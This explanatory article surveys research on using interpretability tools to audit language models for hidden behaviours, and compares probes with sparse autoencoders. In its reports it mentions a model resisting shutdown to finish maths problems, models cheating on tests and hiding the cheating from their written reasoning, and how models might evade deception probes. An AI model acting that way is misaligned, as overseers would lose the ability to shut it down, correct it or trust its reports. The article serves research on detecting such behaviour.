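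Autoencoders helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight with an autoencoder, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with each of two of the black-box tools. For the model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. Some failures therefore came from the agent, and a more capable one might get more out of the same tools.

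### Why planted behaviours may be easier to find

Training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave a conspicuous trace. For example, when researchers have trained a model to keep a word secret, an investigator can look for the word among concepts that are active just before the model starts its answer but that the conversation hasn't mentioned. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, point out that similar strategies work on the model from Anthropic's audit. But they doubt these strategies would work on behaviours that arise in ordinary training, where the cause is often something in the prompt and no concept looks out of place.

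To find out, the researchers collected surprising behaviours from models' answers to real users' prompts. For example, in 26 of 30 answers, Gemma 3 27B wrote that a piece of code produced numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The names of two parameters, "max" and "min", apparently caused the mistake, because it appeared in only 1 of 30 answers after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

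They then showed an AI predictor the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. None of these predictors did better than one that read only the conversation. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

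The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the tool that writes descriptions explicitly described the causal link only 0.6% of the time. Knowing what a model represents was therefore not enough to predict what it would do. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the missing information may be in the weights or circuits, or that it is in the activations but current tools don't extract it.

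The test excluded methods that alter activations, because using them would have been too much like running the experiment and looking at the answer. It also covered only behaviours that someone could explain by editing the prompt. Interpretability might be more useful for questions such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested, but it is much harder to check whether the tool is right about those.

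Neel Nanda described another natural case in his interview with Wiblin. A model had resisted attempts to shut it down, and his team wanted to know whether this was a sign of something dangerous. They read the model's written reasoning and found, without needing an interpretability tool, that it was trying to finish a set of maths problems. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, it stopped resisting.

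More realistic training can also make planted behaviours harder to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) trained 61 small models using seven methods. Some models learned the behaviour in a separate step at the end, as in most auditing games, and others learned it during a normal stage of training. Interpretability tools often had more difficulty detecting the behaviour when it was learned during a normal stage. Models still differed widely in how hard the behaviour was to detect, even after the researchers accounted for how strongly each model showed it.

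Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that some recipes for planting a behaviour in a model also damage its general abilities, and that interpretability tools' success at recovering the behaviour varies with this damage. A high success rate in an audit may therefore depend as much on the training recipe as on the tools.

### Probes and autoencoder features

Investigators sometimes already know what they are looking for. A developer may want to detect harmful requests, for instance, and can collect labelled examples of them. The simplest method that uses activations is a linear probe, which calculates

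$$\text{score} = w \cdot x + b$$

where $x$ is the list of activations and training on the examples sets $w$ and $b$. The probe flags a request if the score is high enough. An alternative is to apply the same formula to a few latents from a sparse autoencoder. If one of them really represents harmful intent, a classifier that relies on it should keep working on unfamiliar requests. An ordinary probe might instead learn some accidental property of the examples, such as their length.

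In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoder features could detect harmful requests, including some unlike those used in training. The features did worse than linear probes, which also need little compute. Partly because of this result, the team deprioritised basic research on sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues also found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), that simple methods matched autoencoders on several tasks where autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting misleading correlations in data.

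Researchers disagree about what the comparison shows. Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat an ordinary probe, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful concepts won't necessarily generalise better. In the exchange he reposted, a member of the DeepMind team replied that a gap this clear suggests the autoencoder had failed to find the right concept. Another commenter pointed out that reconstruction error puts the autoencoder at a disadvantage. The model's own concept might also differ slightly from the one in the labels, in which case a latent for the model's concept would classify the examples less well even though it described the model more accurately.

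A simple classifier of the kind Greenblatt favoured is useful for detecting known dangers with plenty of examples, but developers can't train one for a behaviour that nobody has thought of. Marks also expects interpretability to be most useful where suitable examples are hard to obtain. For example, it might be difficult to collect data that separates a model telling people what it believes from one telling them what they want to hear.

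### Web agents that choose missing buttons

An agent is a language model that takes actions over many steps. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B as an agent that operates websites. At each step, the model received a list of the actions available on the page and had to choose one. In 32.6% of 2,071 steps, it chose something that wasn't on the list. For example, when asked to find a particular car, it tried to type into a search box that didn't exist.

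A linear probe could partly predict these errors before the model had written anything. Given a random invalid action and a random valid one, the probe would score the invalid one higher about 80% of the time. Steering the model along a probe's direction corrected, at best, 85% of the invalid actions but made 7% of the valid ones invalid. If those rates held for the whole collection, the share of invalid actions would fall from about 33% to 10%, and steering would have caused roughly half of the remaining errors.

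That is useful, but the result depended heavily on the prompt's format. When the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list, the probe became much less accurate and steering had much less effect. The direction had apparently captured something about the format as well as the error.

Attempts to explain the error went less well:

- Adjusting selected attention heads and MLP layers fixed at most 8.9% of invalid actions.
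- The features that best separated invalid from valid actions in an existing sparse autoencoder mostly promoted words unrelated to the error.
- Activation patching showed that the list of actions influenced the choice, but not which of its properties mattered.
- In half of the valid steps, the model had already used the same page element earlier, so it could recover the choice from its history even when the researchers corrupted the list.

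Aghzal and colleagues argue that standard circuit methods assume a few components at one moment produce a behaviour, whereas an agent's choice may depend on many components and earlier steps. They studied only one small model and one type of error, which a few lines of ordinary code could catch without interpretability by checking whether the chosen action is on the list.

### Finding a behaviour and ruling one out

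When a tool suggests that a model has a hidden behaviour, investigators can often confirm it by talking to the model, even if much of the network remains unexplained. If an audit finds nothing, how reassuring that is depends on how often such audits miss hidden behaviours.

Suppose that 10% of models have a dangerous hidden behaviour (an invented figure), and that an audit detects it with probability $d$ and never raises a false alarm. If a model passes, the probability that it has the behaviour anyway is

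$$\frac{0.1\,(1-d)}{1-0.1\,d}$$

| Share of hidden behaviours the audit detects | Chance that a model which passes has one |
|---|---|
| 22% | 8.0% |
| 58% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The first row uses the average success rate on the hardest models that Sheshadri and colleagues built, and the second uses their best tool's rate on all 56 models. Passing the weaker audit would barely change anyone's opinion of a model, although it would still catch about one dangerous model in five. Nobody knows the detection rate for deception that arose in ordinary training, but the evidence on planted behaviours suggests it could be lower.

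One reason it could be lower, which Wiblin raised with Nanda, is that a new model might deceive people in a way that looked different inside from anything researchers had seen. Nanda doesn't expect interpretability to rule out deception, but he told Wiblin that "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful". He wants developers to combine several imperfect safeguards, so that one may catch what another misses.

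How much it helps to combine safeguards depends on whether they miss the same things. Two methods that each catch half of all deceptive models will together catch 75% if their failures are independent, but only 50% if they fail on the same models. Sheshadri and colleagues found some evidence that methods can complement each other. With Petri's summaries, the agent found a model's habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 using chat alone. For a model that withheld information to protect animals, the agent succeeded 60 times with chat alone and 37 times with the summaries. But on models trained on transcripts and penalised for confessing, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

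Nanda gives a reason to think interpretability might fail in different cases from the other methods. A deceptive model can control what it writes, but hiding the relevant activations is probably harder, since a tool can read them before the model realises it may be watched. This advantage depends on models getting little feedback about whether they have escaped detection. If developers trained a model until a deception probe stopped detecting anything, the model might become honest, or it might learn to represent deception in a form the probe can't read. Similarly, when OpenAI researchers trained models not to mention cheating in their written reasoning, the models kept cheating without mentioning it.
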